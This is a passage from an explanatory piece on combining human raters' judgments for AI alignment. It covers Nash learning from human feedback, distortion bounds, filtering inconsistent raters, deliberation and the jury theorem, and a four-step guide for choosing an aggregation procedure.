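*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, rather than scoring individual answers. For the 23 rankings above, with no limit on drift, that mixture is 64% B, 27% A and 9% C. C wins under the Borda count, so it would go from the most favoured answer to the least common if a developer switched from Borda to Nash learning.

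These results assume that raters have fixed utilities before anyone asks them, that utilities can be compared between people, and that the aim is to maximise average utility. A developer who treats raters as voters may reject that aim. If raters construct their preferences when asked, the average depends on how the developer words the questions. Rules that favour broad approval over strong but divided support need more than one comparison per rater, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, though two can be enough under certain conditions.

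Some disagreements don't need a single answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting a chatbot give different answers to users in different groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This approach suits coffee and poems better than questions where an answer to one user could harm someone else.

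### What constructed preferences add

If raters form their preferences while answering, a developer needs to decide how to treat each kind of response before combining them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and fixing the task or screening the raters when responses are measurement artefacts. For constructed preferences, they recommend improving the questions and interpreting the answers cautiously. They would train without such reservations only on genuine preferences, using methods that allow for disagreement.

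Raters could also discuss an issue before they judge it, which might bring up considerations that each would otherwise have missed. But the evidence that this helps is weak, because discussing both sides of an issue didn't make answers more stable in Zaller and Feldman's study.

Discussion also weakens the independence that the jury theorem requires. If five raters who are each right 60% of the time talk until they agree, the group has to be right more than 68% of the time to beat a majority vote taken without discussion. For questions of fact, collecting independent judgments before any discussion is therefore safer. For contested values, influence between raters isn't necessarily a flaw, because people who must live with a decision may want to hear each other's reasons.

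### Should developers remove inconsistent raters?

The case for removing raters is strongest when there is a right answer. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and two others guess. Removing the two who guess raises the accuracy of the majority vote from 72% to 78%. It loses nobody's view, because the guesses carry no information.

When raters are deciding something, removing some of them can change the outcome. Suppose 100 people vote on whether a chatbot should discuss the effects of an illegal drug, and 55 say yes. A consistency check then removes 30 people who said yes and 10 who said no, so the vote becomes 35 to 25 against. If the people removed had no opinion, the new result may be more meaningful. But if they saw good reasons on both sides and most leaned towards yes, the decision now excludes people who had a view but found the question hard.

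Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, which is some evidence that filtering out inconsistent raters wouldn't mainly remove one demographic group. But their measure tends to class lenient raters as inconsistent, so filtering by it could still remove a point of view. A developer could then make a chatbot more cautious and mistake this for an improvement in data quality. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

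*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* also warns that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Developers can reduce this risk by setting the criteria before they see the results, publishing the outcome with and without the filter, and comparing the filter's effect with that of removing the same number of raters at random. They can also discard individual responses instead of everything a rater submitted, since a rater who guesses about greetings may have firm views about privacy. On a contested question, inviting inconsistent raters to reconsider seems fairer than excluding them.

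### What counts as good data

A developer who wants to estimate a fact or a shared preference can treat agreement between raters as evidence of quality, but if the developer wants the raters to decide, high agreement may be a sign that the panel is too narrow.

| Check | If raters estimate something | If raters decide something |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Evidence of quality, unless they share a bias | No evidence of quality, and perhaps a sign of a narrow panel |
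| Questions with known answers | Show which raters deserve more weight | Show whether raters understood the task, but not how they should vote |
| Who is on the panel | Matters if different people know different things | Matters because people left out have no vote |
| The rule for combining judgments | Test which rule is most accurate | Justify the rule before seeing the results |

The last two rows concern coverage and legitimacy, which developers often leave to chance. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that in practice "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whichever people the developer had the budget to sample. It also argues that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, as when majorities have supported discrimination. Even a well-run vote may therefore need limits that the voters can't remove, and those limits need a justification too.

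Asking the public for principles rather than ratings doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked for principles, but *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the project's process offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results on voting.

### Choosing a procedure

A developer can choose a procedure by asking four questions in order:

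1. **Could all the raters be wrong?** If so, the task concerns factual accuracy. Ask people who know the subject, collect their judgments independently, and give more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. Remove people who are guessing.
2. **Can different users get different answers without affecting anyone else?** If so, the task is a matter of taste. Learn what each user or group likes, and repeat some questions to check that the preferences last. If everyone has to get the same answer, an average or a compromise is reasonable.
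3. **Is the standard the developer's own to set?** This covers company policy and the product's style. Write the policy down, compare ratings with the developer's own judgments, and correct raters who misapply it. Disagreement is a reason to clarify the policy.
4. **Does one answer have to serve people with conflicting values?** Recruit a representative panel, test several wordings, and allow discussion. Choose the voting rule in advance, give everyone an equal vote unless there is a public reason not to, and report what the minority wanted.

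People can disagree about the answer to the third question, as in Coyne's example of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won an election.

Many tasks also combine several types of question. In the painkiller example, a pharmacist should judge whether the answer is accurate, and users can have whatever tone they like. Whether the chatbot should withhold some information to prevent misuse is a question of values. A developer who asks raters about each part separately can combine their ratings with a rule that suits that part. The three psychiatrists' rubric did not separate out disclaimers in this way.
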